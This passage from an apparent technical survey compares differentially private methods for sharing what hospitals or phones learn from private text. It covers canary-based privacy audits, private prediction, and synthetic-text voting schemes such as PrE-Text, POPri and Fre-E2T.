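Suppose a hospital trains 1,000 models, and the attack reports the canary in 200 of the 500 models trained with it and 25 of the 500 trained without it. The TPR is 40%, the FPR is 5%, and with δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives ln 8, or 2.08. These counts are partly due to chance, so auditors use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true rates compatible with a count. With 95% confidence that both limits hold, the TPR is at least 35.7% and the FPR at most 7.3%, so ε is at least ln(0.357/0.073), or about 1.6. If the hospital had advertised ε = 1, its proof or its code would be wrong, but the audit would not contradict a claim of ε = 8.

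The number of trials limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. If the attack were right about all 1,000 models, the intervals would still allow a TPR of 99.3% and an FPR of 0.7%, so the lower bound would be only 4.9, even for a model that printed the canary every time.

The one-number model has an ε of about 2, but even the most accurate attack gives a much smaller lower bound. That attack uses the model's yes-or-no answer, and its rates of 60% and 40% give a bound of 0.4, or 0.2 after the correction for chance. The model's ε is as high as 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ because of values of w above about 850, which occur once in 11,000 runs with the note and once in 94,000 without it. An audit of 1,000 models will almost never include one.

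Auditors often get around this by assuming that the noise acts like Gaussian noise and converting the two rates into μ. For the one-number model, this raises the corrected result from 0.2 to about 1. Modi, Balaji and colleagues warn in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) that such shortcuts can inflate the result and sometimes lack formal justification.

### What audits of private models have found

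*Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of auditor. A white-box auditor sees the model at every step of training, and a hidden-state auditor sees only the final model. A black-box auditor plants a canary before training and sees only how the final model responds to it.

White-box audits measure a privacy loss close to the proven ε. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports nearly matching values on natural datasets, using only two training runs, and notes that federated learning can give an attacker white-box access. If the server receives an update after every step, the proven ε should therefore be treated as a realistic estimate of the privacy loss to that server.

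Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, gave the attacker much less. Their attack used only the final model's loss on the canary. They trained image classifiers at ε = 10 and compared ordinary starting weights with weights they had pre-trained to make the canary stand out:

| Training | Audited ε, ordinary start | Audited ε, chosen start |
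|---|---|---|
| Whole network, MNIST | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| Whole network, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| Last layer only, CIFAR-10 | 9.19 | 9.33 |

The proven guarantee is the same in all six cases. On CIFAR-10, an audit using only the ordinary starting weights would have measured a seventh of the leakage found with the chosen ones. Pre-training on similar data makes the gradients of ordinary images small, so the canary's gradient is easier to detect. This matters for federated fine-tuning, which always starts from a pre-trained model, sometimes one that the server supplies.

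The bottom row shows that hiding the weights may achieve little. The attacker saw only one number per model and still recovered most of the proven ε. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, so the result also shows that convexity doesn't guarantee a noticeable gain in a run of ordinary length. But all these runs used full batches, for which hidden-state theory predicts no gain in the worst case. The number the attacker saw was also an exact loss, which response sharing doesn't reveal.

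Audits of language models have found much less. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, ran the first black-box audit of such models and found a lower bound of about 1 for a model trained to ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues used the final weights of Gemma 2. As canaries, they used tokens that never occur in the training conversations, and they checked how far each token's entry in the embedding table had moved. They varied the batch size and set the noise to keep their own estimate near 6:

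| Batch size | Standard ε | Estimated ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The standard ε more than tripled while the audited value barely changed, which suggests that standard accounting overstates the leakage from small batches. The black-box audit and the audit of the weights at the largest batch size both found a quarter of the proven ε, so the two studies do not show that outputs leak less than weights. Even this comparison is rough, because the models and canaries differed.

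### Why a low result proves little

An audit's result depends heavily on the canary. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), random canary images gave a lower bound of 0.48 for a classifier fine-tuned at ε = 8, while optimised images gave bounds several times higher than those from earlier methods. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a value of 0.09 for Pythia-1b, a small language model, at ε = 5. A value this low could mean that the model leaks almost nothing or that the test was weak.

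Mitchell and colleagues show that an audit with weak canaries can pass a model that has almost no protection. They fine-tuned Gemma3 1B with LoRA and a noise multiplier of 1/256, which gives practically no formal guarantee. Established canaries, including random tokens and real emails, all stayed below the level that the paper treats as concerning. Only canaries written by a language model at a high temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, rose above that level.

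Several membership tests on private language models are of little use for comparing values of ε. Noor and colleagues measured AUCs of about 0.49 for LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B at ε = 3, 5 and 8, compared with 0.66 and 0.98 without DP. Ran and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 10 for Llama-2 and found that lowering it gave little additional protection. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports attack performance close to random guessing for a LoRA adapter at ε = 10.

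These results are reassuring about those particular attacks. But a test that can't distinguish ε = 3 from ε = 8 also can't detect any further protection from hiding the weights. If an attacker who sees token probabilities already scores 0.5, which is chance, an attacker who sees only text can't do worse.

Modi and colleagues lowered the audited ε to nearly zero without changing the proven one, and with little loss of accuracy. They used a version of DP-SGD that regularly drops the records with the most unusual scores, such as the largest gradients. Canaries are unusual by design, so the filter tends to remove them. They conclude that either the filtered training is more private than theory predicts, or the field needs better tests.

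### An audit of response sharing

To find out whether hiding the weights helps in practice, an audit has to compare both kinds of access on the same privately trained models. Mitchell and colleagues made such a comparison only for models trained without noise. For the ten hospitals, it could work like this:

1. Train one hospital's model many times, with a canary note in a random half of the runs. Keep the base model, the other notes, the prompts and the incoming consensus responses the same in every run. This is a fair test because differential privacy allows the attacker to know all of them.
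2. Save the adapter and the 500 responses from each of the three rounds.
3. Attack the adapters directly. For the text, train an attack model on the responses, as Mitchell and colleagues did with synthetic emails.
4. Repeat the audit with several canaries, prompts and noise levels, including no noise.

The audit needs different canaries for each attacker, because the strange texts that Meeus and colleagues found easiest to detect through the model would make generated text look safer than it is. Some prompts should be on the canary's topic, and some runs should start from a base model chosen to expose the canary. The one-number model would be a useful check on the audit, because its true ε is known and its answers leak as much as its weights.

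Mitchell and colleagues used 64 chips for three hours for each private fine-tuning run of a 1-billion-parameter model, so an audit that needed 1,000 such runs would take 192,000 chip-hours. Planting many canaries in a single run takes far less compute, but *UniAud* (2025) warns that black-box audits of this kind are much looser than white-box ones and may understate the risk.

The audits would be most informative if the result for the adapters were close to the proven ε and the result for the responses were far below it. That would be good evidence that hiding the weights reduces leakage in practice, although the hospital would still have to state the same ε. If both results were low, the comparison would be inconclusive. If the result for the responses were higher than the result for the adapters, the attack on the adapters must have been too weak, since anyone with an adapter can generate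 the responses. If ordinary prompts brought the result for the responses close to the proven ε, hospitals could not rely on hiding the weights for extra protection.

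## Adding noise to the outputs instead of the training

DP-SGD protects a hospital's adapter even if the adapter never leaves the hospital. A hospital that shares only responses could instead train without noise and randomise its responses, which researchers call private prediction. The local model itself is then unprotected, so the hospital can't publish it or let outsiders query it freely. Unlike with private training, every answer also adds to the privacy loss.

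### Randomising labels

The simplest method is randomised response, which comes from surveys with embarrassing questions. Suppose a hospital's classifier labels a public X-ray either "pneumonia" or "healthy". The hospital sends the classifier's label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, it sends the classifier's label 73% of the time. Anyone who receives "pneumonia" can't be sure that it was the classifier's label, but a vote over many clients is still usually correct.

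This protects one label, but the hospital wants to protect one patient's record, and one training record can change the classifier's labels for many public images. The more labels one record can change, the more noise each label needs. If it changes 30 labels, the privacy loss is 30 times as large. To keep the total at ε = 1, the hospital has to give each label an ε of 1/30, and it then sends the classifier's label only 50.8% of the time.

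In DP-FedCT, the private variant of the label-sharing protocol FedCT, each client writes its labels as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each public example, a column for each class, and a one under the predicted class. The client then applies the XOR mechanism, which flips entries at random. The flips can depend on one another, and *PROVGEN* (2022) uses this dependence to match patterns in genomic data. The mechanism is ε-DP if the number of entries one record can change, multiplied by the size of the parameters that control the flips, is at most ε. The smaller these parameters are, the closer each flip is to a fair coin toss.

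Abourayya and colleagues derive the limit from stability, meaning how much a model's loss on an example changes, on average, when that example is replaced in the training data. For n public examples and a stability rate β, they conclude that one record changes at most

nβ + P√(nβ(1 − β)) + P²/3

labels, rounded up, except with a small probability. P is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability. With 500 public images, a β of 2% and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, P is 4.26 and the limit is 30 labels.

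This isn't strong enough for differential privacy, which needs a limit that holds for every dataset and every record. Stability is an average, and a hospital's only X-ray of a rare disease could change far more labels than a typical one. The failure probability concerns which data the hospital happens to have, so a patient whose record exceeds the limit has weaker protection every time the hospital sends labels. The derivation also treats changes to different labels as independent, although a record that shifts the boundary between two diseases would change the labels of many similar images together.

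### What DP-FedCT's experiments show

In the experiments, Abourayya and colleagues estimated the limit instead of calculating it. They took one client's data from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and created 100 neighbouring datasets. With 50,000 public images, the largest change they found was about 3,000. A sample of 100 gives little information about the most influential records, because even if none of the 100 exceeds the estimate, up to 3% of all neighbours could exceed it, at 95% confidence.

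The paper also reports that if one record could change all 50,000 labels, the noise used for ε = 0.1 would give a worst-case ε of about 1.7. By the paper's own definition of sensitivity, this figure should be about 3.3, because changing a label alters two entries in the table, one for the old class and one for the new.

The reported accuracy is harder to explain. Dividing ε = 0.1 by 3,000 leaves about 0.00003 per entry. If the flips are independent, the client must flip each entry with a probability of at least 49.999%, which makes the table practically random. Correlating the flips doesn't obviously help, since the privacy limit also covers what the correlations reveal. Clients should therefore learn nothing from one another. This is plausible on FashionMNIST, where DP-FedCT reached 80% and clients that trained alone reached 79%. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DP-FedCT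 reached 86% and clients that trained alone reached only 76%. Random labels can't add ten points, so the noise in that run was probably much weaker than ε = 0.1 requires. Abourayya and colleagues say the majority vote cancels the noise, but the majority of five practically random labels is also practically random.

Their guarantee also covers only one table of labels. Clients send a new table at every exchange, so a hundred exchanges at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10.

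### Hiding one vote among many

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) limits a record's influence without any assumption about stability. A hospital could divide its 5,000 records into 50 sets of 100 and train one classifier on each set, without noise. Each record then affects only one classifier. The classifiers vote on the class of each public image, and the hospital adds noise to the vote counts and releases the class with the highest noisy count. A separate student model learns from these labels.

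Suppose 44 classifiers vote "pneumonia" and 6 vote "healthy", and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 5. The noise reverses the result about once in 25 million votes. If one record had changed one vote, the split would be 43 to 7, and the noise would still reverse the result only about once in 5 million votes. The released label is "pneumonia" either way, so it reveals almost nothing about the record. With a split of 27 to 23, the noise reverses the result 29% of the time, and changing one vote raises this to 39%. Close votes therefore account for most of the privacy loss.

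Standard accounting does not include this difference. Moving one vote changes two counts by 1, which gives ρ = 0.04 per answer. For 500 answers, ρ is 20 and ε is about 50. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) gets a much lower total by measuring how clear each vote was and answering only selected queries. Queries are most useful when the classifiers agree but the student is unsure.

An ε that depends on the votes depends on the private data. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) points out that even checking whether such a total ε has exceeded the budget reveals something about that data.

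Ten hospitals could also cast one vote each, with noise added to the vote counts to hide whether any particular hospital took part. But with the same noise, even a unanimous vote would give the wrong result 8% of the time. Secure aggregation could hide the individual votes from the server, because vote counts, unlike sentences, can be summed.

### Choosing each token privately

A language model also chooses from a fixed list each time it picks a token, so a hospital could protect a response one token at a time. Adding noise to the token probabilities works badly because the list is so long. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) calculated that Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.2 to match the privacy of their own method. Their model's vocabulary has 256,128 tokens, so even if the model were certain of the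 next token, this noise would give a different token the highest value about 15% of the time. Fewer than 1% of 30-token passages would contain no such error.

Newer methods use randomness that is already there, because language models normally pick tokens by sampling. PMixED, the method of Flemings and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Split the private text into N separate parts and fine-tune a LoRA adapter on each, without noise.
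2. For each new token, choose each adapter at random with probability q.
3. Compute the next-token probabilities pᵢ of each chosen model and p₀ of the public base model.
4. Replace pᵢ with the mixture λᵢpᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p₀. Use the largest λᵢ, up to 1, that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of p₀.
5. Average the mixtures and sample one token from the result. If step 2 chose no adapters, sample from p₀.
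6. Add the token to the text and repeat until the text ends or the token budget runs out.

If an adapter assigns a high probability to a patient's name and the public model assigns it a very low one, step 4 gives the adapter almost no weight. If the two models' predictions are roughly the same, the adapter can have full weight. The allowed distance depends on the total ε and on the number of tokens, which the hospital has to fix in advance.

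The guarantee protects each adapter's entire share of the text, because removing that share removes only one adapter. A hospital that gives all of a patient's notes to the same adapter therefore protects the patient, not just each note.

Flemings and colleagues tested PMixED with 80 adapters for GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At ε = 8, perplexity was 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for fine-tuning without privacy, so PMixED kept about half the benefit of fine-tuning. Its perplexity was about one point lower than DP-SGD's, although DP-SGD protected only single examples. But this ε covers only 1,024 tokens, or eight responses of 128 tokens. With a budget of 8,192 tokens, perplexity rose by 1.6.

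### What 64,000 tokens cost

In one round of response sharing with 500 prompts and 128 tokens per answer, a hospital releases 64,000 tokens. Suppose each token has an ε of 0.01, so that one note can change a token's probability by at most about 1%. Simple addition gives

64,000 × 0.01 = 640.

*Private PoEtry* (2026), which protects examples placed in a model's prompt, divides its budget over the tokens in this way when it uses simple addition. *SelPE* (2026) uses advanced composition for repeated releases. For k releases with ε₀ each, its standard form is

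ε = ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε₀(e^ε₀ − 1).

At δ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 12.1 and 6.4, so the total ε for private prediction is about 19 for one round and about 40 for three. With private training, ε was 2.5 for one round and 4.3 for three. To match 2.5 in one round, private prediction would need an ε of about 0.002 per token.

These totals assume that every note can influence every token. Amin and colleagues instead give each synthetic text its own batch of notes. Each note then affects only one text, so the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of texts, as long as there are enough notes. To generate a text without fine-tuning the model, they put each note in a separate copy of the prompt, run the model on all the copies, and combine the results to choose the next token.

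*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reduces the number of notes needed to generate each text. Before sampling, a language model gives every token a raw score, which reflects grammar and general knowledge as well as the note. InvisibleInk also scores each token without any note, and limits only the difference between the two scores to the range from −C to C. It then averages the limited differences over the batch, adds the average to the scores computed without a note, and samples from the result.

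If a note raises the score of a patient's surname by 9, InvisibleInk with C = 1 counts the increase as 1. In a batch of ten notes, the average then rises by at most 0.1, which raises the surname's odds by only about 11%. An increase of 0.4 is under the limit and counts in full. Amin and colleagues limit the whole score rather than the increase and recommend a C of about 10, so they need much larger batches.

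For T tokens, B notes per batch and a sampling temperature τ, InvisibleInk has

ρ = TC²/(2B²τ²).

If the hospital uses each of its 5,000 notes for one answer, more prompts mean fewer notes per answer. With 128 tokens, C = 1 and τ = 1, one round gives these values of ε at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Public prompts | Notes per answer | ε, private prediction | ε, private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
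| 100 | 50 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 25 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 10 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 13.4 | 2.5 |

Private prediction, which adds noise to the outputs, gives a smaller ε than adding noise during training for up to about 200 prompts. FedCoFiT uses 500, and with private prediction, three rounds of 500 prompts each would give an ε of 11.3.

The hospital can move this point by doing more computation. If it uses 100 notes for each of the 500 answers, each note contributes to ten answers, but its influence on each token is a tenth as large. The ε for one round falls from 6.1 to 1.8, but each token takes 101 runs of the model instead of 11.

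The calculation also requires a model that hasn't been trained on the hospital's notes. If a model were fine-tuned on all of them, any note could affect every answer, including answers whose batch doesn't contain it. The hospital would have to use the public model, a model trained only on the shared responses, or separate adapters, as in PMixED.

### When each approach works better

A small ε is of little use if the generated text reflects nothing from the private notes. Vinod and colleagues used TinyLlama to generate 1,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records. They used MAUVE, where higher scores are better, to measure how closely the results resembled real summaries. TinyLlama scored 68.6 without the notes. With 31 notes per summary, their method, InvisibleInk, scored 75.0 at ε = 10 but only 69.2 at ε = 1, so the notes added almost nothing at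 the stricter setting. The earlier method of Amin and colleagues needed 127 notes per summary to reach 70.1 at ε = 10.

Private training tends to work better when a hospital has plenty of notes and needs a lot of text. Amin and colleagues compared classifiers trained on thousands of synthetic examples and found that the best privately fine-tuned generators still beat private prediction. (The fine-tuned generator was also a larger model, with 8 billion parameters compared with 2 billion.)

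With only 1,024 news items, the order reversed, and private prediction did better than private fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning has to protect the whole model before it produces anything, and with too little data, all the model's output is poor. Private prediction can still produce a small amount of usable text from so little data. A clinic with a thousand notes and fifty prompts might therefore do better with private prediction.

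EPSVec generates text without private training. As described in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026), EPSVec compares a frozen model's internal representations of private texts with those of texts the model wrote itself. It clips the differences, adds noise once, and uses the resulting vectors to steer the model at every token. Every response is post-processing of the same noisy vectors, so the privacy loss doesn't grow with the amount of text.

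### A cheaper guarantee that covers less

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, measured how much of the possible improvement over the public model PMixED kept on long outputs. It kept at most 56%, and only 1–3% when the budget had to cover a million tokens. PMixED had 8 to 32 adapters in this test, compared with 80 in the original experiments. Their own method kept 98% of its possible improvement at every length from 100 to a million tokens.

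One method replaces differential privacy with PAC privacy, which limits how much an attacker's guesses about a secret improve on average, assuming a known random process chose the secret. The method trains 128 adapters, each on about half of the records, and picks one at random as the secret. All 128 adapters vote on every token, and noise hides the secret adapter's vote. At 83% of positions, all the adapters agree and no noise is needed.

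At the strictest setting, an attacker who guesses whether a record was in the secret adapter's half of the data is right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens. The same formula gives a limit of 50.3% after 64,000 tokens.

But every record trains 64 of the 128 adapters, and all 128 help determine which tokens can appear. The method hides which adapter is the secret one, but its guarantee places no limit on what an attacker can learn about whether a record is in the collection, which is what matters to a hospital patient. In one test, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made the adapters trained on a planted text reproduce it perfectly. An attacker could not tell whether the secret adapter was one of them, but the planted text still appeared in the output, about equally often in either case.

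## Private votes on text written by the server

Private training and private prediction both protect text that a client's model writes. Clients can instead leave the writing to the server. In this design, the server's model generates candidate texts, and each client scores them by how closely they resemble its private text. The server receives only noisy totals of the scores, keeps or imitates the best candidates, and trains a model on the result. (PATE also adds noise to vote counts, but its voters are models trained on private data, whereas here the clients don't have to train anything.)

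The server gets information about the private text only from these totals. By the post-processing rule, the synthetic texts and every model trained on them have the same privacy guarantee as the totals. In FedCoFiT, by contrast, each hospital's final model is trained on its own notes without added noise.

### Why scores are easier to protect than text

Each client's scores form a list of numbers, one per candidate, in an order that all clients share. Unlike sentences, these lists can be clipped to a maximum norm, as in DP federated averaging, and added together. Secure aggregation can compute the sum without showing the server any single list, so each client needs to add only a share of the noise.

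The lists are also short. If each of d numbers has noise with standard deviation σ, the total noise has a Euclidean norm of about σ√d. This is about 45σ for 2,048 scores and 9,000σ for the 82 million parameters of DistilGPT2, while one client's clipped contribution has a norm of at most 1 in both cases. Sending fewer numbers leaves ε unchanged but makes the noise much smaller relative to the contribution.

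### One round with four candidates

Suppose ten people each have one private message on their phone, and the server proposes four candidates. Each phone votes for the candidate closest in meaning to its message. Removing one person changes one count by 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives ρ = 0.125, or an ε of about 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Each phone adds a tenth of the variance, which is noise with a standard deviation of 0.63 in every count. One possible outcome is:

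| Candidate | Votes | Total noise | Released total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running ten minutes late | 6 | −1.1 | 4.9 |
| Can you send me the invoice? | 3 | +2.3 | 5.3 |
| Happy birthday to your sister! | 1 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| The ferry is cancelled | 0 | +1.7 | 1.7 |

The server has access to only the last column. If it subtracts a threshold of 2 and discards any negative results, the first two candidates remain, with weights of 2.9 and 3.3. The server then generates variations of them for the next round.

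The noise has put the invoice ahead of the more popular message, which happens in 14% of such rounds. If the same ε has to cover ten rounds, the noise rises to 6.3 and the order is wrong 37% of the time. With 1,000 phones voting in the same proportions, the gap would be 300 votes and the noise wouldn't affect the order.

Private voting works better for ten hospitals than for ten phones if the hospitals protect single notes rather than whole hospitals. Each of their 50,000 notes can then contribute one vote, so 2,000 candidates get an average of 25 votes each. Over ten rounds at the same ε, the noise in each total is again 6.3, and the largest of the 2,000 noise values is typically about 22. Common kinds of note would stand out clearly, but a condition that appears in only a handful of notes would not.

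### Private evolution with many clients

This procedure is called private evolution. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, and Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, adapted it to text held by many clients. Their version works as follows:

1. The server starts with public texts and sends the clients an embedding for each one.
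2. Each client counts how many of its private texts are closest to each candidate, and adds its share of the noise.
3. Secure aggregation adds up the counts, and the server subtracts a threshold.
4. The server draws surviving candidates in proportion to what remains.
5. It hides random words in the survivors and has a small language model fill the gaps. "Running ten minutes late" might become "Running two hours late".
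6. After 11 rounds, LLaMA-2-7B uses the survivors from all rounds as examples and writes two million similar texts.

The experiments had 1,250 clients and a user-level privacy guarantee with ε = 1.29 and δ = 3 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows how often DistilGPT2 predicted the next token correctly after different kinds of training. DP-Prompt is an earlier method in which each client uses its own model to paraphrase its private texts, with enough randomness to satisfy DP, and then sends the paraphrases.

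| Training | Job ads | Forums | Microblogs | Code questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | 69.5% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Public text expanded by LLaMA, no votes | 70.2% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 63.5% |
| DP-Prompt | 67.3% | 63.6% | 64.2% | 59.9% |
| DP-FTRL, weight updates | 70.3% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| PrE-Text | 71.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Private text expanded by LLaMA, no DP | 73.0% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 68.7% |

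DP-Prompt did worse than using no private data at all, because its clients send text and so can't share the noise.

PrE-Text did best among the private methods, but the second row shows that a third to three-fifths of its gain over public web text came from LLaMA's writing rather than the votes. Except for the code questions, the private texts also came from an old web crawl that LLaMA-2 may have been trained on, a risk that Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

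### Training the server's model on the scores

PrE-Text discards the losing candidates and never changes the model that writes them. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, use the losers as well. In their method, POPri, the server's model is LLaMA-3-8B, and a round goes like this:

1. The model writes ten responses to each of 1,800 prompts, and the server sends the embeddings of all 18,000 to the clients.
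2. Each client computes the average similarity between each response and its private texts, clips the list of scores to length 1, and adds its share of the noise.
3. Secure aggregation adds up the lists.
4. For each prompt, the server pairs the response with the highest total with the one ranked fifth.
5. It fine-tunes the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response of each pair more likely relative to the other.

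After up to 20 rounds, the model writes a million texts, and the server trains DistilGPT2 on them.

Similarity scores work better here than votes for the nearest candidate. Most of the 18,000 responses would get few votes or none, and noise alone would determine the order of ten responses without votes. Choosing the fifth response is a compromise, because the second may really be better than the first, as in the invoice example, while the worst may be so unlike the clients' text that the model learns little from the comparison.

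To avoid text that LLaMA-3 had already seen, Hou and colleagues collected biology abstracts from bioRxiv and speeches from the US, UK and Canadian parliaments, all published after the model's training data ends. These are DistilGPT2's next-token accuracies at a user-level ε of 1 and δ = 3 × 10⁻⁶:

| Method | Clients send | bioRxiv | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Nothing | 60.6% | 68.4% |
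| DP federated averaging | Weight updates | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| DP-FTRL | Weight updates | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| PrE-Text | Votes | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | Scores | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning without DP | No privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

On the abstracts, POPri closed about 69% of the gap between no fine-tuning and fine-tuning without privacy, while DP federated averaging closed 9%. On the speeches, POPri closed 48% and DP federated averaging closed 13%.

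The comparison probably understates how well weight sharing can perform. DP federated averaging scored the same at ε = 7 as at ε = 1, even though the noise at ε = 7 was almost six times smaller, so something other than noise must have limited its score. It ran for only 20 rounds, whereas weight sharing ran for 100 in the PrE-Text experiments.

The table also has no row for DistilGPT2 trained on LLaMA-3's text without any scores, so it doesn't show how much of POPri's gain came from the clients. Hou and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on the number of clients. But in their setting with 1,000 clients and ε = 1, each total has noise of 19.3, while the typical total can't exceed about 7.5 (1,000 divided by the square root of 18,000). Either the many preference pairs average out much of this noise, or much of the gain has another source, possibly the choice of checkpoint. In each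 round, the server kept the model version whose text was closest to a validation set of real text, and the stated ε doesn't cover that choice.

The "user-level" guarantee also protects individual speeches rather than speakers, because each speech counts as a separate client. A politician who gave 50 speeches counts as 50 clients.

POPri moves most of the computation to the server. A client uploads 18,000 numbers per round, instead of the 82 million needed for DistilGPT2, and uses about 0.01 seconds of GPU time instead of 4.8. The server uses almost four GPU-hours per round.

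### What the server can learn by choosing the candidates

A server that writes the candidates can plant some that resemble a particular person's messages and watch their vote totals. The noise is meant to limit what the server can learn this way. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) measured how much such a server can learn from one round of private evolution with about 100 participants and a proven ε of 1.695. The server knew the target's texts and could replace 64 of its 8,192 candidates, but otherwise followed the protocol.

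With ordinary candidates, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of about 0.26. Planting paraphrases of the target's reviews or tweets among the candidates raised it to between 0.56 and 0.68. The highest value, 1.11, came from inventing a user whose texts were random strings and planting matching strings. Other people's votes partly hide the target's votes for normal text, but nobody else votes for random strings, so the target's votes for them are easy to see.

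A server that follows the rules can therefore realise about two-thirds of the proven privacy loss, at least against a very unusual user. Hiding the individual votes and sending so little data doesn't make the proven ε an empty worst case. (The clients would have trouble spotting planted candidates, because in PrE-Text and POPri they receive embeddings instead of readable text.)

### Averaging the private texts in popular regions

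Private evolution and POPri need clients to return for repeated rounds, but phones don't do this reliably. Fre-E2T, the two-server method of Bao and colleagues described earlier, needs clients for at most two short phases, one to find the popular cells of the embedding grid and one to average the embeddings in those cells. The server can then turn the averages into text and have GPT-2 paraphrase it without contacting the clients again.

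Fre-E2T can scale the noise to the width of a cell because two texts in the same cell are almost certainly close together. δ accounts for the small chance that they are far apart. An average over all possible texts would need enough noise to hide a change from one end of the embedding space to the other.

An average also shows which direction a candidate should move, while votes show only how many private texts are near it. Bao and colleagues compared Fre-E2T with Aug-PE, a version of private evolution for text stored in one place. As ε rose from 4 to 16, the text Fre-E2T produced from averages got closer to the private data, while Aug-PE's text barely changed.

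The two methods covered the common texts about equally well at ε = 4, with Fre-E2T slightly ahead on two of four datasets. But Aug-PE's text was more useful for training. Classifiers predicting Yelp star ratings reached 49% accuracy when trained on Aug-PE's text and at most 35% when trained on Fre-E2T's, compared with 63% for real reviews and 20% for guessing. At ε = 8, the scores were closer, at 51% for Aug-PE and 46% for Fre-E2T.

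### Keeping the output away from rare texts

In the four-candidate example, nobody had written about a ferry, but noise gave the ferry candidate a total of 1.7, so it would have survived with a lower threshold. Suppose an eleventh person joins whose only message is about a cancelled ferry. The candidate then has one vote instead of none, which raises its chance of surviving only slightly. Differential privacy limits only that increase, so the output may still contain a text very similar to the eleventh person's message.

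Fre-E2T adds a separate limit, called semantic support protection. A text counts as rare if fewer than t private texts lie within a distance r of it. For every rare text, the probability that any output falls within a chosen distance of it must be at most δ*, a small preset number. Fre-E2T meets this limit by dropping cells with too few reports and releasing only averages over many texts, which tend to lie far from any isolated text.

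An empty area in the output doesn't reveal a rare text, because the method avoids all sparsely populated areas, and the area around a rare text is sparse whether or not its owner takes part.

The formal result covers the noisy averages but not the finished text, because turning an average into words or paraphrasing it can move it closer to a rare text. In tests at ε = 4, about one rare text in 100,000 had a synthetic text within distance r. Aug-PE's protection was much weaker, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

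This protection suits a company that wants to know what people commonly ask a chatbot. It has a drawback for hospitals, which could often learn the most from each other's notes about rare diseases. The coverage scores above count only common texts, so they don't reflect this drawback.

### Google and Apple

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a system very close to private evolution. A language model writes synthetic emails on many topics, without access to anyone's messages. One might be an invitation to play tennis. Apple sends embeddings of these emails to a small number of devices whose owners share analytics data. Each device compares the embeddings with a few of its recent emails and reports the closest synthetic email, with randomness added to the report. Apple learns which synthetic emails are chosen most often overall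 and can generate variations for another round, for example by replacing tennis with football. It uses the results to train and test features such as email summaries.

Apple does not state a value for ε. For a related system that finds popular prompts for custom emoji, it says that hundreds of people must use a term before the system can discover it. This threshold gives some idea of the noise, but converting it into a privacy guarantee requires knowing how many devices take part and how often.

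Google uses synthetic text to train models for its Gboard keyboard, but clients do not vote on the text. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) describes how public language models write chat-like text, which replaces web text in the first stage of training, before private federated training begins. Xu and Zhang report that this change raised next-word accuracy before private training by a relative 22.8%. After private training, the advantage was slight, and training on users' data was still essential.

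For its proofreading feature, Google also uses private data to choose among synthetic texts. Small Gboard models, trained with federated learning and DP, score each text, and texts that look more like real typing get more weight when Google fine-tunes the larger proofreading model. The weighting also relies on a handful of results from live tests with users (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*). Google states an ε for several of its launched Gboard models, but not for the synthetic data or the whole process. Google's private training relies on a trusted server, which secure voting would not need.

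### What the server's model cannot write

Clients can only vote on text that the server's model produces. Hou and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only English and a client whose texts are all in Spanish. The client still has to score the English candidates, and its scores may push the model towards text that is useless to that client. Training on the client's own text doesn't have this problem. If hospitals use local abbreviations that the public model never writes, voting can't introduce them.

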